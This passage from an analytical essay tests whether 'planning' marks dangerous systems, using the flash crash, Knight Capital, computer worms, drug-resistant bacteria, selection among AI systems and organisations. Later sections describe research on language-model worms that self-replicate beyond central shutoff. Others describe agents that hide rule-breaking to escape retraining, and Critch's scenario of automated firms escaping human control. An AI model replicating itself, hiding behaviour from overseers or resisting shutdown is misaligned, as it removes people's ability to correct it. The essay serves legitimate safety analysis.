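The threshold is just above 11 units of extra volume per unit sold, where 9% of the extra volume equals the sales that produced it. Above that, the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell or trading stops.

These numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have happened in the real crash. The program sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. In the 14 seconds before the halt, according to the regulators' report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Nearly all of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program counted it all as demand.

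### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers.

In the later, published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues compare, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. The pattern for market makers changed during the crash, but the pattern for high-frequency traders did not change significantly while prices were falling. Neither group was willing to hold many contracts. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 and the market makers never more than 1,500, so their combined holdings stayed below 6,000 while a program was selling 75,000.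 Other traders bought most of the excess contracts, and many of them probably sold shares at the same time to hedge, which carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market.

The same behaviour therefore did more harm on Thursday, the day of the crash, than it had on Wednesday. High-frequency traders make part of their money by trading just before the price moves. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales in which the seller accepted a buyer's standing offer, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before a price drop. On a calm day, this makes the price change a few milliseconds earlier. When the price is already falling, it can make the price fall further. Just before the halt, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply.

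The early version of the paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The published version draws no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. The unchanged pattern also doesn't show that the traders' programs were reflexive, since both fixed rules and a planner that expected the usual strategy to stay profitable would produce it.

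### Disputes about the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants rejected the explanation that the selling program set off the crash. The media identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

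This defence relies on what "normally" happens, but hardly any buyers were left. While prices were falling, investors reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. The program sold 35,000 contracts, roughly equal to that gap. Without those sales, long-term buying and selling might have roughly balanced, although other people would also have traded differently.

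A human planner may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept. He pleaded guilty the next year. On May 6, 2010, he used a program to place very large sell orders that made the market look weaker than it was, but he switched it off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao planned to profit from small price movements. Even if his orders helped drive buyers away, he did not plan the crash, and as far as anyone knows, neither did anyone else.

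### Knight Capital's old code

The 2010 crash needed many traders, but a single firm's software can do great damage in less than an hour. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an installation error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to decisions going back nine years:

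1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a piece of order-handling code called Power Peg, but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that had told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
4. When customers' orders reached that server on August 1, they turned on Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.

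Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. It bought $3.5 billion of unrequested shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but these emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technicians tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, so orders sent to those servers activated Power Peg there too.

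By the definition used here, this harm resisted correction for a while, because its source spread when staff tried to stop it. But the staff spread it by mistake, and the software did not respond to them in any way. Disconnecting it at the first sign of trouble would have ended the problem, but Knight had no procedure for doing that. The company survived the first week only because other firms invested $400 million, and it later merged with a competitor. After the merger, it paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

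### Simulated investors and the hot stove

Neither the selling program nor Power Peg could learn. Newer trading programs often can, and an experiment by Kartik Anand and three other economists suggests that how they learn affects market stability. The European Central Bank published a summary of the experiment, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The experiment simulates a run on a mutual fund. Several AI investors each decide whether to keep their money in the fund or withdraw it. If the underlying economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do. If the economy is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves, so nobody has a good reason to leave. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

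Some of the investors used Q-learning, the model-free method that raises or lowers an action's score according to past rewards. They all redeemed, even when the economy was strong. The other investors were language models, which read a description of the situation, reasoned about it, and never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range they were unpredictable, because identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do.

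The economists attribute the Q-learners' behaviour to the "hot stove" effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose staying in the fund pays 10 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 8, while redeeming always pays 5. A Q-learner has correctly scored staying at 8 and gives each new result half the weight. After one default, its score for staying drops to 4, so it redeems. While it redeems, it doesn't see what staying would have paid, so the score remains at 4. Only a random experiment could correct it, and designers usually make these rarer as training goes on.

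Here the learners without a model were less stable. An investor with even a rough model of the fund could work out that one default does not make a strong fund a bad investment. This is a problem for using the planning criterion to decide which trading programs to worry about, because replacing reasoning systems with simpler learners could make runs more likely.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the language models had also learned a great deal of economics from their training data, while the Q-learners learned only from their own results. Reasoning also caused a problem in the middle range. When the economists gave each language model slightly different private information about the economy, the models' beliefs converged and they acted alike. The same treatment had no effect on the Q-learners. Acting alike is not always an improvement, because investors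 start a run if they all decide to leave.

### What regulators expect

Financial regulators worry more about trading programs acting alike than about how intelligent any one program is. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM), warns that firms using similar models and data may all react to a shock in the same way, making flash crashes more likely. It recommends testing models for this before a crisis.

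The AFM gives an example from April 2025, when an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 rose from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM treats this as a feedback loop between trading models, but human traders also read the post, and the price swing alone does not show how much each contributed.

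The AFM also describes how a program might learn to spoof by trial and error. If its buy orders raise the price at which it later sells, it will be rewarded for placing them. The program could learn this without representing other traders, whereas Sarao had to understand why his fake orders would move the market.

In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings, especially if their objectives drift away from what their owners or the public want. She raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and an international research hub to learn which design features lead agents to herd. It had already told Parliament in April that it rejected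 the charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, took the speech as a sign that the Bank, which had for years called existing rules sufficient, might want rules made specifically for AI.

These are warnings about what could happen. The AFM says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread, and Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

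### Why the pause worked, and when it would not

The flash crash was large, fast and unplanned, but the selling program did not react to the five-second halt. It kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The halt worked because it gave buyers time to return. During those seconds, traders could place or withdraw orders but could not complete trades, and the market then reopened with an auction.

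Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares so that staff could check whether the prices were real, which removed buyers just as small investors' automatic sell orders arrived. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices had recovered, and the early version of *The Flash Crash* judges that such events probably do little harm to the market's ability to allocate money and risk.

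For a crash like this to do irreversible damage, several things would have to be different. Most importantly, it would have to last longer relative to the time firms have to pay their debts. A firm that had bought $100 of S&P 500 futures or shares with $5 of its own money and $95 of loans would have been insolvent after a fall of 5.1%, and solvent again by 3:08. If its lenders had seized and sold its assets at the bottom, the loss would have been permanent, and the forced sales would have pushed prices down further. The damage would also last longer if nobody could cancel the worst trades, as is usual with cryptocurrencies. Even then, the likely result is a financial crisis, which is much less severe than the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

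Stopping a crash would also be harder if no single authority could halt trading. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a single halt covered everyone. Trading programs currently reach markets through brokers and exchanges, which can cut them off. The AFM suggests that greater autonomy could create incentives to set up unauthorised routes that bypass these intermediaries. An exchange's pause would not stop trading on those routes.

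Finally, traders might anticipate the halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day of trading under the rule and again three days later, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The selling program of 2010 could not have anticipated a halt, because it had no representation of the exchange's power to stop it.

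## Computer worms and evolving pathogens

A five-second pause on one exchange was enough to stop the flash crash, but nobody had a similar way to stop Slammer, a computer worm that began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. A worm is a program that sends copies of itself to other computers, where they run without anyone opening or installing anything. Slammer was 376 bytes long. Each copy sent more copies to random internet addresses as fast as its host's connection allowed. A copy infected any computer it reached that had a particular flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had issued a fix the previous year.

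Slammer did no planning. It compared no outcomes, and it didn't even keep a list of the machines it had already reached.

### How Slammer grew

According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the early spread followed a logistic curve, which is the solution of this equation:

dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and r is the initial rate at which one infected machine infects others. The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. It is close to 1 at first, so growth is exponential. As it shrinks, more copies land on machines that already have the worm.

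Random guessing was enough to produce a high r. Each copy of the worm tried about 4,000 addresses a second out of roughly 4.3 billion. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 57,000 was vulnerable, so a copy found a new victim about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The figure of 75,000 is a minimum, which may explain the difference.

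With r = ln 2 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.0815 per second, and one infected machine at the start, the solution is

I(t) = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−rt))

The logistic equation gives 133 infected machines after one minute and about 14,000 after two. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds if nothing slows the growth. Under the logistic equation, only half the machines are infected by then, and 90% are infected after 165 seconds.

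The real worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, but it spread more slowly than the equation predicted once its copies began to compete for bandwidth. If 75,000 machines had each kept trying 4,000 addresses a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The actual peak, reached after about three minutes, was a little over 55 million.

People responded quickly by normal standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble with an emergency call centre's terminals.

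Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has. The Slammer worm poses a problem for this argument. Computing power is a standard example of power in his sense, and Slammer gained it by spreading from one computer to 75,000 in a few minutes, without representing what computers are useful for.

Worms with destructive instructions have cost far more. NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, did over $10 billion of damage. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from the journalist Andy Greenberg. Western governments concluded that Russian military intelligence had released the worm against Ukraine. It also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Whoever released NotPetya planned the attack, but probably didn't intend it to reach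 Rosneft.

A defender of the planning criterion can therefore argue that worms do harm only because human planners write and release them. Worms of this kind also can't adapt. Each exploits a fixed set of flaws, and Guan and colleagues note that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread.

### Drug resistance without foresight

Neither reply works for bacteria, which have no author and do adapt. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Bacteria meet all three, whereas Slammer failed the first because its copies had no heritable differences.

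In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant in response to an attack. They grew many separate cultures of one bacterium and then exposed each to a virus that kills it. If exposure triggered resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, so the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arose by chance while the cultures were growing, a culture where it arose early should have had many survivors, and most others few or none. The counts varied enormously, so the resistant bacteria must have existed before the virus was added.

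Chance variants can take over a population quickly. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists an antibiotic, and treatment doubles the ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria each generation. After n generations the ratio is 2ⁿ ÷ 100,000,000, so the two are equally common when n = log₂(100,000,000), or about 26.6.

| Generation | Resistant share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 1% |
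| 27 | 57% |
| 34 | 99.4% |

For the first 20 generations, a doctor would probably notice only that the drug was working. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in ideal laboratory conditions, so 27 generations could take nine hours. The tuberculosis bacterium divides about once a day, so 27 generations would take nearly a month.

Mohsen Naghavi and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet* that bacterial resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that those patients would have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections. They estimated that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths that year, and forecast that resistance will cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050. The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to treatment.

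This harm resists correction because trying to correct it makes the resistant strain spread. If "dangerous" means able to do harm that resists correction, evolving bacteria are a false negative for the planning criterion.

### What selection cannot do

Carlsmith replies in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses lack the relevant agency and intelligence. This is true of bacteria, but it matters only if agency and intelligence would make them much harder to stop.

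The treatment of tuberculosis suggests that pathogens can overcome countermeasures without planning. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council reported a trial of a new antibiotic, streptomycin. Patients improved at first, but resistant strains emerged in most of them. In a second trial, published in 1950, resistance emerged in about two-thirds of the patients who took streptomycin alone, but in only about a tenth of those who took a second drug with it.

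Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and that one in 100 million resists drug A and one in 100 million, independently, resists drug B. About ten bacteria resist A. If the doctor gives A alone, those ten multiply until there are a billion again, of which about ten also resist B, so drug B fails too. If the doctor gives both drugs at once, a bacterium must already resist both to survive. Only one in 10^16 does, so about one patient in ten million would carry such a bacterium.

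Natural selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful next month. A pathogen that could plan, and expected drug B, could prepare for it while drug A was still in use, or hide until the treatment ended. An evolving pathogen also has to change through intermediate variants that can each survive, so doctors can block it by making the required step too large.

Bacteria can get around both limits, though. They swap whole genes, even between species, so their variants are not always small changes. They may also carry defences against drugs they have never been treated with. Their ancestors evolved these defences, without foresight, against similar antibiotics that soil microbes were making long before modern medicine. In 2011 Vanessa D'Costa and colleagues reported finding resistance genes in 30,000-year-old permafrost.

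Smallpox shows how much a pathogen's lack of foresight can matter. It killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century, but the virus never evolved a way around the vaccine. Health workers traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural case was in 1977. By contrast, Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a fungus people have carried around the world had probably driven 90 amphibian species to extinction. Replicators that can't plan can evidently wipe out a species that has no way to organise against them. People have an advantage over pathogens because only people can plan. Carlsmith worries that they could lose that advantage to an AI system that planned better than they did, and the footnote is strongest when read as a claim about this difference in planning ability.

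### Trying things out in the world

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* helps to explain why one might say that a chess engine plans and evolution doesn't, even though both try many options and keep the best. It divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process produces candidates, scores them and tries again, and only its final result matters. A control process has a single run, in which every action affects what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A chess engine does both, because it has one game to play but picks each move by searching through many possible ones.

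The engine's candidates exist only in its model, so it loses nothing by discarding a bad one. Natural selection has no model and tries its candidates in the world, where the failures die. This makes it slow and wasteful, and people can watch it happen. Hospitals regularly test patient samples and can see resistance rising years before a drug becomes useless. Garfinkel made a similar point about a would-be conqueror who has to learn by trial and error. But resistance still kills more than a million people a year, so early warning has not been enough to control it.

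Demski draws a related conclusion about AI, that a trained system might be very effective at bringing about an outcome without any internal search, as a plant is. He thinks such a system could be severely misaligned but would not plan a "treacherous turn", in which it behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. Bacteria fit this description, because a resistant strain does not hold back to avoid causing alarm. Demski adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident about this.

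He also has doubts about the distinction itself. Evolution is his standard example of powerful selection, yet it never reaches a final result, and each generation has to live with what the last one produced. He considers whether "selection" and "control" are two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system, and says at the end that he is probably still somewhat confused. However he resolves this, the difference in the consequences of trials depends only on whether they take place in a model or in the world.

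### Selection as a source of planners

A selection process can produce things that don't share its limits. Evolution has no foresight, but it produced people, who can plan ahead. A criterion for danger based only on whether a process plans would have missed evolution throughout the almost four billion years it took to produce them.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this arrangement as two nested levels and argues that in many systems a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains a faster inner one. The outer process learns little from each trial but responds to what really happened, while the inner one learns quickly but may be misguided. The two can favour very different behaviour. For example, evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but the human planners it produced invented contraception.

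Training an AI system is also a selection process in a broad sense, although it differs from evolution in an important way. The usual method, gradient descent, has three steps:

1. It measures the network's error on a batch of examples.
2. It calculates, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error.
3. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

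Evolution can't do the second step. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and an organism's whole life yields little more information than how many offspring it left. Gradient descent is far more efficient as a result, but it has no more foresight than evolution. It changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, without representing what the finished network will do in the world. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the system makes several attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores.

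Such methods can produce planners even though they involve no planning. Bush and colleagues examined a small example, a Sokoban agent that learned to form plans although nobody gave it a world model or a search procedure. Anyone applying the planning criterion to AI therefore has to examine the trained system, and keep examining it as training continues, because the training method alone would reveal no cause for concern.

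Carlsmith points out that people can control much about how they build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. He leaves open whether this control will be enough, and he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering".

### Would selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection will shape AI even if developers try to prevent it. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, largely through competition between companies and between countries. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others, whether or not anything intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a grazing animal but doesn't know this. It makes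 an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant.

AI systems could meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They differ from one another, developers build new ones from the code and data of old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks imagines companies that tell their systems never to break the law competing with companies that tell theirs not to get caught. He expects that the second group will usually do better because it has more options, and that people will copy what succeeds.

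Lewontin's conditions are very easy to meet, however. Hendrycks himself says that web browsers have evolved, and Chrome replaced Internet Explorer mainly because people preferred it. Breeders have made dogs friendlier by selecting them over thousands of years. When the conditions are met, some traits will spread, but which ones depends on who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks can answer that a product may spread by only appearing useful, and that people under competitive pressure will check products less and less carefully.

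He also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of some variants leaving more copies than others. The second is the effect of copies differing from their originals. The equation is true of any population by definition, so it can't show that the first term will outweigh the second. When developers repair a fault between one version and the next, the repair counts toward the second term.

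Suppose 20 of 100 AI agents break rules when it benefits them. Each of these leaves 1.5 copies on average, and each of the others leaves one. There are now 30 rule-breakers among 110 agents, or 27%. If developers find and retrain half of them, the share drops to 14%, below the original 20%, even though selection favoured breaking rules. If they find only a fifth, the share is 22%. They need to catch at least 8 of the 30 to keep the share from rising above 20%. The outcome therefore depends on how well people can detect the behaviour, and agents that hide it would escape retraining.

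The speed of selection is uncertain too. Hendrycks says millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. At one new model a month, an 80-year lifetime would span 960 generations. His figure requires AI systems to produce their successors with little human involvement, and in that case people would already have lost most of the control his argument says they will lose. He also writes that Darwinism becomes worrying when it acts on agents, which can behave flexibly and affect the world directly, so his worry isn't about selection alone.

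### Worms that run on language models

Programs that combine replication with a language model did not seem imminent in 2025. UK AISI tested five leading models on the component skills of self-replication and found no credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of them and were improving rapidly. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including the models' difficulty in retaining context.

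In 2026 researchers built working examples. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Palisade Research showed that models could break into vulnerable test machines, copy themselves there and start copies that continued the process. Guan and colleagues tested a prototype worm in 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, and it spread to 61.8% of the network on average. The worm ran an openly available model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have cut it off.

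The worm's language model examined each target, worked out an approach, and revised it if it failed. This is planning by Carlsmith's standard, and it removes the main weakness of older worms, because the worm can look for another route when one flaw is patched. In the tests it also exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed only after the model's training ended, because it could read the public warnings about them. Selection could have found those vulnerabilities only by trying variants until one happened to work.

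The worm planned how to spread, but people had given it that aim. It may also have had little strategic awareness, since a program can work out how to enter a machine without representing why the machine's operators might want to stop it. Adding a model can therefore let a self-replicating program plan without making it the kind of planner Carlsmith fears most.

Other replicators remain as simple as Slammer. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates text that spreads between AI agents by getting each one to pass it on. Like the liver fluke, the text can't plan, although the agents that spread it may well do so. Checking the text for planning would therefore miss the danger, and inspecting the agents individually might reveal nothing wrong with any of them.

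Planning makes these worms much slower than Slammer. Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, expect a worm that lives on cheap household devices to double in days. If it doubled every two days, it would take about a month to spread from one device to 75,000, compared with 138 seconds for Slammer. People would have time to respond, but they would have no central point where they could shut it off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months from this. The larger model GLM-5.2 could already complete the whole process in their tests, but the tests were simplified and left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

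Outside experts told Live Science that they worry more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also acknowledges that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. But lacking a motive doesn't make copies easier to remove once they are running on many people's machines.

Selection could eventually make worms act as if they had a motive to spread. Copies of a model's weights are normally identical, so selection can't act on them, but copies that rewrote their own instructions would vary. Guan and colleagues built limits on spreading into their prototype. In a population of worms that could rewrite such limits, any copy that lost them would leave more descendants than the copies that kept them, without anyone having planned it.

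## Corporations, bureaucracies and markets

Bacteria can't plan, and neither can a population of them. Organisations are harder to classify, because whether an organisation plans doesn't follow from whether its parts do.

### A planner built from programs that don't plan

Carlsmith's automated chief executive splits one job among four programs. A made-up example shows where the planning comes from:

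1. One program proposes three plans: closing a factory, launching a cheaper product and bribing an official.
2. Another forecasts that these would add $40 million, $30 million and $90 million to earnings.
3. A third predicts that a panel of human judges would reject the bribe.
4. A fourth divides the factory closure into jobs and sends them to other programs.

The choice comes from the connections between the programs, which pass on the most profitable plan the judges would accept. The forecaster itself does not rank high earnings above low ones. If a threatened strike made closing the factory worth $20 million less, the system would launch the product instead. A human executive with the same aims would do the same, so we can predict the whole system's behaviour by treating it as a planner, which is all Carlsmith requires. He stresses that designers built this system to plan, but he also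 thinks modular systems could come to act like agents in ways nobody designed.

Whether the system counts as planning depends on which parts it includes. Without the fourth program, the other three only write plans, which Carlsmith doesn't count as planning. People can also do some of the jobs, and he thinks they may be a useful check. But a person whose work doesn't really constrain the system might as well be another program, and he expects companies to come under pressure to replace people who slow things down.

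An ordinary company has much the same structure, with people in place of programs. Carlsmith classes corporations and nations as "human" agents, without implying that they are harmless. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, classes corporations as artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with people. Carlsmith's label fits a company run by people, but it fits less well as programs take over more of the jobs.

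### How a group can disagree with its members

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a theory of when groups are agents. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and acts when the two don't match. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems easily meet this definition. List and Pettit's own example is a simple robot that finds cylinders lying on a table and stands them upright. The robot could do this without comparing possible futures, so an agent in their sense need not plan in Carlsmith's sense.

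One argument that groups can be agents in their own right draws on a problem with voting. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a plant if demand will grow and the government will grant a permit, but not otherwise.

| | Will demand grow? | Will the permit come? | Build the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
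| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but majorities hold that each condition is met and that the company should not build. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can turn every combination of individually consistent views into a complete and consistent group view while giving all members equal influence and treating every question the same way.

To avoid contradicting itself, the board has to override the majority on something. If it voted only on the two conditions and accepted whatever follows, it would build the plant, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has views of its own, which nobody could work out by polling its members one question at a time. List has since argued, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), that group agents and AI systems are two examples of a similar phenomenon.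 Philosophers still dispute whether a collective can be morally responsible, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes, but a group can plan whether or not it is responsible.

The voting example also shows that careful planners can plan badly as a group. A board that voted separately on every question might order machinery in March and cancel the building meant to house it in April. An organisation plans only if its procedures turn its members' views into a single policy that the organisation then follows.

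### Firms and bureaucracies

Most firms engage in agentic planning. They forecast sales, compare budgets and assign work, and economists often predict their behaviour by assuming that they maximise profit. Some firms also plan how to resist attempts to stop them. In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month, more than 400 newspapers carried the companies' statement questioning the evidence. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for about 50 years. The policy had outlasted the executives of 1953, so treating the companies as strategically aware planners explains it better than the character of any one executive does.

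Bureaucracies also have official goals and plans, but much of their daily work is applying rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automatically averaged people's incomes to find those the government had overpaid in benefits. Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year and earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the other half. The scheme spread the A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person seemed to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

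The averaging was a reflexive policy, so an inspector who looked only at the software would have found no planning, but the officials who ran the scheme could plan. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was unlawful without new legislation. When a tribunal ruled against individual debts, the department did not appeal, which kept the method's legality out of the courts. The fixed rule caused the harm, and the harm lasted because people protected the rule.

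### Markets

A market has no board, budget or official goal. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it or switch to something else without needing to know about the mine. A planner might have distributed the remaining tin in the same way, but in the market nobody has compared the possible ways of distributing it.

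This resemblance complicates Carlsmith's "close enough" standard. In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches the same outcome as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with more weight on people who start out richer. An ideal market therefore meets the standard if it requires only that treating something as a planner predicts what it does. Real markets often fail this test. For example, no planner with that aim would have sold shares for a cent during the flash crash.

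A market can still resist correction. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimate that after the United States banned alcohol in 1920, consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60–70% within several years. Smugglers and bar owners each planned for their own business, but the market as a whole had no plan to survive the ban. When the police arrested one smuggler, the high price of alcohol attracted another.

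### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks similar processes could end in human extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted catches up, and if the people at the front drop back, others lead the way. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away from the restaurant.

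His main example, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run companies. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that limit its use lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities start trading with one another and soon need nothing from companies outside their network. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators have no case against them under competition law, which focuses on harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, eventually run out.

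In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce keeps pushing in one direction. He describes this pressure as a control loop but declines to call it an agent, because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it would help. He says it is equally true that many agents together destroyed humanity and that competition destroyed it. The first description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, while the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure.

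Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story never explains why the shareholders do so badly. A firm whose AI systems did what its owners wanted would also automate and trade as fast as possible, but it would spend the proceeds on the owners. If food or oxygen ran short, the firm would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. An aligned chief executive would tell the board what was going wrong.

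Christiano thinks competition puts such firms at only a slight disadvantage. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third. The conclusion depends on human needs costing little, because someone who saved only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share.

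Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought the danger would come earlier. In his version, the automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer, even after it warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Boards at other companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop.

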